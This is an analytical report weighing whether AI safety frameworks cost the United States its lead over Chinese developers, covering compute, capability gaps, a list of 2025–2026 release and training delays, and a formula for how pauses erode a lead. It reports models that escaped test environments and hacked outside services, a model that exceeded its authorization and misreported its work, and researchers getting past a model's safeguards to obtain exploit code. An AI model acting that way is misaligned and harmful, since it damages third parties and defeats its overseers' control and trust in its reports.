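Epoch AI also estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, a falling share. That is consistent with a ratio of 16 to 1 if American companies own most of the rest, since they would then hold a little over 80%. But Chinese companies can use more computing power than they own, because they also rent American chips in data centres abroad. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a study estimating that America would have only 11 times China's compute even if Washington tightened its controls. The studies evidently count compute differently, so 16 to 1 is best read as "more than ten to one".

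The ratio between the two countries' total compute may also be a poor guide to how any two models compare. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains that a model's quality depends on the compute behind a single project, and both countries split theirs among many companies. It put Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15%, OpenAI's at 5 to 10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. If China concentrated its chips in one project and America did not, the gap between the leading projects could be much smaller than the gap between the countries.

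### Customers and prices

China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, and ChatGPT has more than twice as many each week.

Usage looks different among developers who pay for each request. Heffernan notes that Chinese models were often the most used on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. One reason is price. In a Bloomberg Businessweek test, published in Spanish in El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), seven models built the same website for an imaginary coffee shop, and most of the sites worked perfectly. The site cost $48.99 to build with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. It cost $4.35 with OpenAI's budget model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so Chinese companies are not the only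 ones with cheap models.

On easy enough jobs, American models lose their lead in ability. The founder of Polsia, an American start-up, cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model, but said he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem.

### What throws the measurements off

Public tests overstate the ability of models whose developers have prepared for them. A company can train on similar questions or publish only its good results, and the questions and answers can end up in the training data by accident. V4 Pro's results fit this pattern, since it kept up on public science and mathematics tests and fell well behind on the two private ones. However, the private tests may simply be harder, and the top models all score above 90% on the public mathematics tests, which leaves little room for a gap to show. American companies also choose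 which results to publish.

The best American models are not always public. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, and CAISI's comparison covered publicly released models. If American companies hold models back for longer than Chinese companies do, the real American lead is longer than the lead between public models. This error runs in the opposite direction from the others, because a government or company with access to a withheld model already has its abilities.

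People also confuse the gap between open and closed models with the gap between China and America. The two are similar because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed, as Epoch points out. But the open-weight group can include American models, and it leaves out closed Chinese ones such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Anthropic thinks Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models closed. If so, open-weight comparisons will increasingly understate what China can do.

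### From R1 to November 2026

On some measures, DeepSeek's R1 came closer to the top American models than any later Chinese model has. In February 2025 it trailed the leader on Arena, an American model, by five points, according to Heffernan. The State of AI Report had recorded no Chinese model in first place on Arena by its last update before October 2026, which casts doubt on The Next Web's report that American and Chinese models have "traded the lead multiple times" since February 2025.

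The American lead then grew again. By December 2025 no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3 on Epoch's index, although o3 was then eight months old. In 2026 Chinese companies narrowed the gap somewhat with K2.6, GLM-5.2 and K3. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3%. Such percentages tend to shrink as the best models approach the top of a test, so they probably exaggerate how much Chinese companies have caught up.

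By late November, commentators were describing a widening gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Anthropic's new Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. New models that OpenAI and Google released in the same few weeks scored 62 and 61. The blogger Zvi also saw a very large gap on that index between open and closed models.

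The nine months in Ahmed's headline is a projection of how far behind Chinese models may fall. He also reports Epoch's measurement, which put Z.ai's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind. That is a little more than K2.6's five months in April, but about the same as the average since 2023. An earlier report that the gap was widening, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, relied on CAISI's test of V4 Pro. CAISI itself wrote that the American frontier "tends to lead" by roughly eight months, which describes a fairly steady gap.

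Timing explains much of the disagreement. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes a cycle in which a leading company makes an advance, others work out how it did so, and the gap between open and closed models closes until the next advance. Measurements taken just after a batch of American releases will therefore show a wider gap than those taken just after a Chinese release. SemiAnalysis also found that the time open models took to catch up halved with each generation. The November figures do not show this steady narrowing, but they come from an early point in a new cycle.

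### How close is "close behind"?

Chinese developers' public models trailed American ones by roughly four to eight months in 2026, and six or seven months is a reasonable single figure. Premise 1 is therefore true if "close" means less than a year behind, but false if it means level, as Huang's remark suggests. The true lead is probably somewhat longer because American companies withhold some models.

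The gap of six or seven months also reflects how well Chinese companies follow American ones. Chinese companies have far less compute and revenue, and IFP estimates that they would be about twice as far behind if they could not learn from American models. A company that learns from a leader's models can stay half a year behind without being able to advance as fast on its own.

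## Whether safety frameworks have delayed American developers

Premise 2 is that safety frameworks delay American developers. Their lead is six or seven months, so even a few weeks' delay would matter. American companies have held models back, more often in 2026 than in earlier years. But most of these delays had causes other than a framework, and companies do not always explain which rule, if any, called for a delay.

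### Delays to release and delays to development

When a company delays a release, its staff can still use the finished model and start training the next one. Anthropic's employees, for example, had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, while its outside partners waited until April. A delay to development slows or stops training, or the experiments that lead up to it, and so pushes back later models too. A development delay therefore matters more to the argument about China than a release delay of the same length.

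Delays can have causes other than a safety framework. A company may hold a model back because routine testing takes time, the model has reached a threshold in the framework, something has gone wrong, a government demands it, or the product is not good enough to sell. A delay caused by a threshold is clearly due to the framework. A delay for routine testing is only partly due to it, since companies tested their models before frameworks existed.

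| Case | What the company held up | Length | Main documented cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Release of the largest version | About nine months | Fear of misuse |
| GPT-4 (2022–23) | Release | About seven months after training | Testing and improvement |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Nothing documented | None documented | Framework called for stronger safeguards at launch |
| OpenAI's open-weight model (summer 2025) | Release | About seven weeks, of which three for safety tests | Research, then extra safety tests |
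| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | General release | About two months until a similar public model | Anthropic's own judgement about hacking |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Access after release | 18 days | Government order |
| Meta's Muse agent (2026) | Release | "A few months" | Privacy, security and product quality |
| OpenAI's first training pause (summer 2026) | Development | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Hacking incident |
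| GPT-6 Astra (August 2026) | Development and release | Four weeks at most from the warning to first release | Framework threshold |
| Anthropic's training pause (summer 2026) | Development | Several weeks | Probably hacking incidents |
| OpenAI's second training pause (September 2026) | Development | 11 days | Containment failure |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Release | Never released; successor after nearly two months | Poor behaviour in the model |

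### Shorter testing after frameworks arrived

Two of the longest delays came before any company had a safety framework. In one of them, OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019 because it feared people would use it for deceptive content, spam and propaganda. It released the full model about nine months later, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse," according to The Indian Express. Critics still cite the episode as proof that developers exaggerate the dangers.

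OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The company said it spent six months of that time making the model safer and more reliable. Some of this work also made GPT-4 a better product, so OpenAI would probably have done part of it anyway.

OpenAI adopted its framework in December 2023, and its testing then seems to have become shorter. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess new models, down from months. OpenAI attributed the change to more efficient, partly automated tests. The report relied on anonymous sources, and the time testers get is only part of the time between training and release. Even so, the reported change is hard to reconcile with the idea that frameworks had made testing a growing burden, and commercial pressure could evidently shorten testing while the framework was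 in force.

### Two launches in 2025

Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic launched with stronger protections as a precaution, is the clearest early case of a framework changing a release. But Anthropic did not report postponing the release, and it started on the protections early so it could do that work during training. The protections required staff time and extra computing, and they led to refused requests.

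OpenAI twice delayed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the release by about a month, saying that the research team had achieved something unexpected. In July, days before the new date, he postponed it again to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, according to Liberal.gr's *OpenAI*, which relayed a TechCrunch report. Altman explained that a developer cannot recall weights after releasing them. OpenAI published the model on 5 August, roughly three weeks after the second planned date.

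Those three weeks were a delay for safety, and they bear directly on competition with China because Moonshot released Kimi K2, a rival open-weight model, on the day Altman announced the second postponement. But Altman did not say that OpenAI's model had reached a threshold. The delay falls somewhere between routine testing and caution about an unfamiliar kind of release.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the suspension of Fable 5

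Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive work. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. In the model's system card, the technical document published with a new model, Anthropic noted that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, its safety framework, the company assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and judged them all low enough. It did not assess hacking under the policy, which probably explains the note.

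Anthropic restricted the model more than its framework required. It wanted to develop safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous answers, and planned to test them first on a less capable model. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thought the risks were credible and that giving trusted security teams extra time was a reasonable tradeoff. People who share David Sacks's suspicion of Anthropic's motives might see the restriction as marketing.

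The general public got a model of this class, Fable 5, on 9 June 2026, about two months after the partners did. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Development hardly slowed. Before letting employees use Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic held its first review of whether a model might damage the company's internal systems. The review took 24 hours.

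On the evening of 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received an order under export control law that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they were in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days later, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had confirmed the change.

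The US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon found a way around some of its safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that this did not justify withdrawing the model, since other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the exploit demonstration.

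This is Anthropic's account, and the company had a great deal of money at stake in the dispute. An administration official gave Axios a shorter account, which 9to5Mac relayed. The official said the government had already tried and failed to stop the release, and was alarmed when another company claimed to have got past the safeguards. In both accounts, the government caused the suspension. Anthropic had followed its own policy and put the model on sale. The order came three weeks after Trump called off the signing of a voluntary testing scheme because he did not want to endanger the American lead.

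### OpenAI's summer pauses

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software, and four other services. OpenAI then stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

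Astra was not involved in the hacking. OpenAI paused some work on the model on 7 August, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) links the pause to the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) likewise describes the slowdown as required by the framework.

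News coverage tended to merge the two pauses. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, noted that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing at the Critical level, which could suggest that the framework caused the two-week pause. OpenAI's explanation changed somewhat. In August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gave both the hacking and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. In September, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) linked the two-week pause to the hacking and mentioned that the pause had included some of Astra's training. The two-week pause is therefore best counted as a response to the hacking, and the restrictions on Astra as a result of the framework.

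The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August. It wanted higher safety and security standards for the environments in which it would train future versions of Astra. Both causes probably contributed.

OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. Two days later it began giving the model to some cybersecurity customers, with other paying customers to follow, as Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported. That was 27 days after the first warning, but the framework may have delayed the release by less than that, because preparing a release takes time in any case. Axios noted that the release date had been unclear before the slowdown, so outsiders have no planned date to compare with the actual one. However, a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still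 on hold on 18 August, and some of that lost work may have slowed later models.

On 31 August, Anthropic reported that it had also suspended the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks over the summer. The suspension followed incidents in which its models had broken into outside companies' systems during tests, so an incident is the most likely cause.

### The second pause and the missing GPT-6.1 Astra

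On 20 September OpenAI found that a model in training had used a configuration error to get out of an environment meant to have no internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes AI training, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the model reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

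During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. They found flaws in almost every service that still connected the training systems to the outside world. OpenAI fixed the flaws and decided to train its frontier models without live internet access for now. The models practise on stored copies of web pages instead, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. This may hold the models back long after the pause if they learn less from stored pages than they would online.

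In late September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its best model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the update had not met the company's standard for "staying within scope and authorization" or for telling users what work it had done. OpenAI did not cite a framework threshold as the reason. An assistant that exceeds its instructions is dangerous and also frustrating for paying customers, so safety and commercial motives are hard to separate here.

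OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. According to Zvi, it also matched Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index. OpenAI therefore lost one version and nearly two months of sales of an improved model, but nothing suggests that it fell behind its American rivals.

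GPT-6.2 Astra reached more of the framework's thresholds than any earlier public OpenAI model. It was rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, and it was the company's first public model rated High for AI self-improvement, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters, and released the model to paying customers. Reaching a threshold therefore need not delay a release for long if the company has already built the safeguards.

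Meta also had mixed motives for delaying Muse, an AI agent that can connect to services such as email and shopping. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had a good version months before the launch but held it back to get privacy and security right. He also said he wanted "a better product for people", according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg Admits AI Moved Faster Than Metaverse Vision*. He did not mention a threshold in Meta's framework.

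### How many of the delays came from a framework

The restrictions on Astra in August 2026 are the only documented case in which a framework clearly slowed both development and release. A framework also led to the safeguards on Opus 4 and probably contributed to the hold on OpenAI's largest run. Every other delay in the table had a different main cause.

Safety frameworks may have had effects that nobody recorded. The staff Anthropic assigned to safeguards for Opus 4 might otherwise have improved the model. A company may also drop an idea for a model early because it expects the safety work to take too long. Recorded delays could also overstate the frameworks' effects, since a company whose product is late for other reasons may prefer to say that it was being careful.

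The China competition argument is about restraint in general, so counting only the delays caused by frameworks leaves out relevant cases. Chinese developers gain as much time from a voluntary two-week pause as from one that a framework required. Anyone making the argument can fairly include OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview. But abolishing frameworks would not have prevented those delays, and some would have happened without any concern about catastrophic risk, because a company whose software has broken into other companies' computers has legal and commercial reasons to stop and fix it.

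Safeguards can also save time. OpenAI believes the protections it already used for its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but it had not applied them to the research models involved. If it had, it might have avoided the two-week pause and the investigation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a smaller example from before the hacking became public. The company let some staff use a model designed for long tasks, paused access after finding failures that its tests had missed, and then built new tests and controls. By 20 July, limited access had been back for several weeks, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

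### What safety work costs

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimated the cost of safety tests like those that California's SB 53 and similar bills call for. He started with METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that already test models for dangerous abilities, and guessed that they spent about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work, because it pays higher salaries.

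He then guessed that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would cost between $25 billion and $75 billion. At the lower figure, testing would add 0.1% to the cost. He asked people who worked at AI companies whether this seemed right. They told him that most of the burden would be complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, so Alexander settled on about 1% of training costs. He expected the next round of safety demands, such as outside audits and a way to check where chips are, to add perhaps another 1%.

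The estimate helps show that the tests themselves are cheap, but the 1% figure is based on a few informal conversations. It also depends on a very large training budget. If a run cost $2.5 billion and the dollar cost of the safety work stayed the same, the share would be 10%. Alexander considers that he may be wrong by a factor of ten.

He was also estimating the cost of testing and disclosure, but by 2026 OpenAI was paying for much more. The company estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the model use it monitored, including the attempts models generate during reinforcement learning, though the figure varied widely. If monitored work took up a quarter of a company's total computing, for example, monitoring would add 5% to the total. Forlini also reported experts' estimates that OpenAI had spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate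 the hack.

Safety measures can take up a larger share of a developer's time than of its costs. OpenAI's two pauses added up to 25 days, or about 7% of a year, which is far more than Alexander's 1%. The 7% figure overstates the loss from those pauses, because smaller experiments and other research continued, but it leaves out the longer hold on the largest run. Cost estimates also miss the delay when a company is short of skilled people, since a safety engineer cannot do two jobs at once.

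Safeguards can inconvenience customers and lose a company business without delaying development. After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic introduced a new filter that blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding. It had also begun keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards, and acknowledged that this hurt it with customers.

### Progress on Epoch's index before and after

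AI progress sped up after companies adopted safety frameworks. One might expect it to have slowed if the frameworks had badly delayed American developers. Epoch AI calculated in late 2025 that the best score on its index had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of roughly eight points a year. Anthropic had published its framework seven months before the speedup, and OpenAI had published its own four months before.

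The pace of AI progress under safety frameworks cannot show how fast it would have been without them. Over the same period, companies greatly increased their spending on compute, and in late 2024 they began releasing reasoning models, which improved quickly. Frameworks could have slowed progress while these other causes sped it up by more. There is also no good comparison group, because the leading American developers adopted frameworks at about the same time, and companies without one differed in money, staff and chips.

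The answer also depends on the dates compared. Mid-2025 may be a better dividing line than 2023, because frameworks required little of a developer until its models came near a threshold. The best score rose from 130 in June 2024 to 150 in August 2025, a rate of 17 to 18 points a year, and then to about 159.5 by April 2026, a rate of about 13 points a year. This is weak evidence that frameworks caused a slowdown, because single scores on the index are imprecise and the difference may be noise. The comparison also ends before OpenAI's and Anthropic's training pauses, and the index gives little information about unreleased models, where much of the effect of a development delay would first appear.

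### Records that would settle it

The most useful evidence would be a dated history of each model, showing when training ended, when each safety test started and ended, when the safeguards were ready, and when the company could otherwise have started selling the model. Safety tests delay a release only if they finish after all the other preparations. If tests take three weeks while engineers spend four weeks preparing the servers, the tests don't delay the release, even if they are expensive.

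Companies would also have to record their planned release dates before seeing the test results, because a plan written afterwards can make any delay look large or small. To measure delays in development, they would have to record how much compute stood idle or moved to other work during each pause. Minutes of the decisions would help show whether a safety threshold or a commercial concern caused the delay.

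In late November, according to Zvi, OpenAI released figures on how its models' perplexity had improved over time and proposed this as a measure of the pace of development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. The figures cover pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The known pauses of 2026 mostly affected reinforcement learning, which comes later, so they might hardly appear in the figures. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised independent evaluators access similar to their own employees', and those evaluators could check the internal schedules if the companies let them.

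## What a delay would do to the American lead

Premise 3 is that the time American developers lose to safety work would let Chinese developers catch up with or overtake them. A short formula shows how much of their lead a delay would use up.

Let *L* be the American lead in months. Let *d* be the length, in months, of a pause during which no leading American developer improves its models. Let *c* be the share of Chinese progress that depends on learning from new American models. Chinese developers lose that share of their speed during the pause, so they gain *d*(1 − *c*) months on American developers. The remaining lead is *L* − *d*(1 − *c*).

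The table uses a lead of 6.5 months, in line with most measurements. If *c* is 0, Chinese developers continue at full speed even when there are no new American models. If *c* is 0.5, they slow to half speed.

| Length of the full stop | Lead left if *c* = 0 | Lead left if *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 6.0 months | 6.3 months |
| One month | 5.5 months | 6.0 months |
| Six months | 0.5 months | 3.5 months |
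| Twelve months | China 5.5 months ahead | 0.5 months |

Running at half speed shortens the lead by half as much as stopping for the same time. A year at half speed therefore leaves the same lead as a six-month stop, which is 0.5 months if *c* is 0 and 3.5 months if *c* is 0.5. At half speed, the lead would run out after 13 months if *c* is 0 and after 26 months if *c* is 0.5.

The months in the formula are months of progress at the usual speed. The usual way of measuring the gap, which scaling01 calls backward-looking, counts back to when American developers passed the level of the best Chinese model, so it would not show the effect of a stop. After a six-month stop with *c* at 0, the best Chinese model would be only half a month of progress behind. But American developers would have passed its level 6.5 months earlier, so the measured lead would still be 6.5 months.

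### How much depends on *c*

Nobody has measured *c*, so both values in the table are assumptions. Some experts compare China to a water-skier who can never overtake the boat, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Taken literally, the comparison means *c* is 1 and a stop would not shrink the American lead. But Chinese companies also make their own advances, so *c* is probably well below 1.

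The Institute for Progress estimates that China would be 13 months behind on compute alone and that copying closes half of that gap. If copying always closes half of the gap, whatever its size, a stop of *d* months would cut the 13 months to 13 − *d*, and copying would halve that to 6.5 − *d*/2. This is the formula with *c* at 0.5. The assumption that copying always closes half is the weak point, because the estimate comes from a period when American developers kept releasing better models.

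ChinaTalk suggests that China probably benefits somewhat more from following American developers than the estimate implies. For example, Chinese companies can wait a few months and buy training data for much less than American companies paid for it. The essay *America First* also argues that Chinese progress may depend heavily on American models, but it describes this as speculation and recommends measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models.

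For a short stop, *c* is probably close to 0, because Chinese companies could keep learning from the American models already on sale. The value of *c* hardly matters for a two-week stop, where the two columns differ by only about a week, but it matters more for a stop of several months.

If American companies prevented all copying, *c* would fall to 0, but the lead should eventually grow to about 13 months. A six-month stop would then leave a lead of seven months instead of 3.5.

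### The same question in compute

Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, measures the effect of safety rules in compute. He starts with an American advantage of ten to one and estimates that safety rules would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training. At 2%, the advantage falls to 10/1.02, or about 9.8 to one. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, so the lead would shrink by three to six days.

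This works well for tests and paperwork, which mostly cost money, but badly for a pause, which causes delay even if it costs little. The formula is the better guide for a pause.

A lasting limit on compute would shorten the American lead by a fixed amount, whereas running at half speed would shorten it further every month. By the Institute for Progress's figures, each doubling of the compute ratio adds a little over three months to the lead. If American developers halved the compute they used to develop models, they would eventually lose those three months, or about half as much if copying still closed half the gap. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute, or on using AI to automate AI research, would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it.

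### Spending a lead on safety

A lead gives a developer time to work on safety. With a six-month lead, for example, it could stop development when its models became dangerous, spend a few months making them safer, and start again before anyone caught up.

The time is worth most late in development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal about this from today's models. AI systems may eventually do most of this research themselves, but *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that the amount of time they had would still matter.

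Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The present lead is too short for this. Even with *c* at 0.5, a one-year delay would leave a lead of half a month, and a two-year delay would put China 5.5 months ahead. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei accepts that the lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down by themselves. He wants tighter chip controls and better security to widen the lead over three to five years.

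Spending a lead well also requires several things besides the lead:

- The leading American developers have to stop together. If one carries on, the country keeps its lead, but someone still builds the dangerous model.
- They need to recognise when a model is close to being dangerous. If they stop too early, they use up the lead on models that teach them little.
- They need security good enough to stop a rival stealing the model, since a theft could end the lead overnight.
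- They need safety work that is ready to start.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, propose setting thresholds in advance for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would move resources from its riskiest research to making automation safer or to spreading the use of existing AI. They are unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm, and they would also extend the American lead over China to gain more time.

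A developer may also be able to regain the lead it loses by delaying. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is compute, not its few months' lead in research. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. Because some experiments have to wait for others, he thinks this might make American research only about 1.9 times as fast when the two companies' models are equally good. An American company could then match the Chinese company's research speed with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety and security. Or it could use twice as much compute for research as its rival and gradually pull ahead again.

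If Parrack is right, the formula is too pessimistic about what happens after a stop, because it assumes the lead never recovers. But his figure for research speed is a rough estimate, and China might pool its chips in one project while American companies keep theirs separate.

### If AI speeds up AI research

The most serious objection to giving up part of a lead by delaying is that AI may soon do much of the work of improving AI. A company with a slightly better model would then improve it faster, and a small lead would grow.

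For example, suppose better models let American developers work at twice the usual speed while Chinese developers stay at the usual speed. Over six months, the American lead would grow from 6.5 months to 12.5. If American developers stopped for those six months, with *c* at 0, the lead would fall to 0.5. Stopping would leave the lead 12 months shorter than continuing would, rather than six.

However, the same speed-up would leave American developers more room to slow down. If they halved their doubled speed, they would still move as fast as Chinese developers, and the lead would stay at 6.5 months. Amodei makes a related argument about an agreed speed limit on AI that improves itself. According to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*, he thinks slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up "relatively little strategic advantage". But the agreement he has in mind would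 include America's rivals, so it would not be unilateral.

The objection is strongest if American developers stop just before the speed-up begins. Chinese developers could then reach that point first and pull away, and a stop that lasted slightly too long might set American developers back far more than the formula implies. Safety work would also be most valuable at that time.

How much weight this deserves depends on how large the speed-up is. Amodei says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. Fist and colleagues find good evidence of progress towards fully automated AI research, but are less sure how much this will speed up gains in ability.

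### Holding back releases

Delaying only a model's release need not slow a company's research, and it makes Chinese companies wait longer before they can learn from the model.

Suppose that *c* is 0.5 and American developers release nothing new for six months but keep improving their models. Chinese developers would make three months of progress while the Americans made six, so the internal American lead would grow from 6.5 months to 9.5. The lead among publicly available models would shrink to 3.5 months, as in a full stop. If *c* were 0, the internal lead would stay at 6.5 months and the public lead would fall to 0.5.

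ChinaTalk likewise expects release delays to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it. Premise 3 is therefore weak against release delays if the worry is who has the most capable AI, but stronger if the worry is whose models the world uses. Longer delays would also reduce American companies' revenue, which pays for compute, although ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies would gain all of the lost revenue.

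Release delays also do less for safety than a stop. They help against misuse by customers, but the models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still inside OpenAI's testing systems.

### Small delays and an uncertain lead

Critics can accept that each safety measure is inexpensive and still worry about the total. Alexander considers ten measures that each add 10% to the cost of training. Together they would double that cost and reduce a tenfold compute advantage to fivefold. By the Institute for Progress's figures, this would shorten the American lead by a little over three months before accounting for copying, which is enough to matter. Alexander replies that people who worry about losses of this size should worry much more about selling advanced chips to China.

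Pauses can also add up. If all the leading American developers stopped for 25 days every year, the total length of OpenAI's two pauses in 2026, they would lose a 6.5-month lead in about eight years with *c* at 0. This calculation assumes that the lead never recovers, but the lag that Epoch AI measures has both grown and shrunk since 2023.

A developer that skips a safety measure may still be slowed by setbacks. Parrack points out that OpenAI's setbacks in 2026 have already delayed it by weeks to months, and he thinks a steadier pace might be just as fast overall. Sam Altman, by contrast, said that safety measures such as monitoring would make progress slower than it could be, but that this was worth it.

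American developers do not know exactly how long their lead is. Even David Sacks, whom 80,000 Hours quotes as saying that "every month counts", has given figures between three and nine months. ChinaTalk would add two months to the measured lead to account for unreleased American models.

If the lead is between 4 and 8.5 months and *c* is between 0 and 0.5, a stop would use up the whole lead in 4 to 17 months. American developers who believed they were 6.5 months ahead and stopped for six months could end up two months behind.

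This is a good reason not to plan a stop that uses up nearly the whole lead, but a weak reason to oppose short stops. Even if the lead were only four months and *c* were 0, a one-month stop would leave three months. Developers could also stop for a few weeks at a time and check new Chinese models before each extension, though this would work less well if Chinese companies kept their best models secret.

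### Which kinds of restraint could lose the lead

Premise 3 is a strong argument against a full stop of six months or more by all the leading American developers, and against running at half speed for a year or more. Either could use up most of the lead if Chinese developers kept going. The argument is strongest if AI is about to speed up its own development.

The China competition argument is weak against pauses of a few weeks and against testing, which would shorten the American lead by days at most if Alexander's estimate is right. It is even weaker when only one company pauses, because its American rivals can continue and keep the country's lead. That company may still fear a long pause, because those rivals are the ones most likely to overtake it.

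## What Chinese developers have promised and what Chinese law requires

Chinese companies have signed several sets of safety promises since 2024, and Chinese law requires them to pass a review before release, which American law does not. Both facts are reasons to question premise 4, that Chinese developers would not hold back in return if American ones did. People who make the argument often treat this premise as obvious.

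### Zhipu and the Seoul commitments

In May 2024 Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government listed one Chinese company among them, Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

Each signatory promises to publish a safety framework that says when a severe risk would be intolerable. It also commits, according to MLex (2025), to "not develop or deploy" a model in extreme circumstances if it cannot keep the risk below that level. Anthropic and OpenAI use the same if-then structure. The organisers expected the signatories to share their work before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

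By then three Chinese companies, including MiniMax, had signed the commitments. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that none of the three had met them by October 2025, and calls compliance in the rest of the world patchy.

### The AI Industry Alliance's promises

Far more Chinese companies signed a domestic version, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Its first list of 17 companies includes DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, but not Moonshot.

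Under the six commitments, a company must put someone in charge of safety, staff a safety team and set "realistic safety risk baselines". It must red-team its models before every release or update. It must also protect training data and customers' data, test the security of its computer systems, tell the public what its models can and cannot do, and study the risks of new uses such as AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

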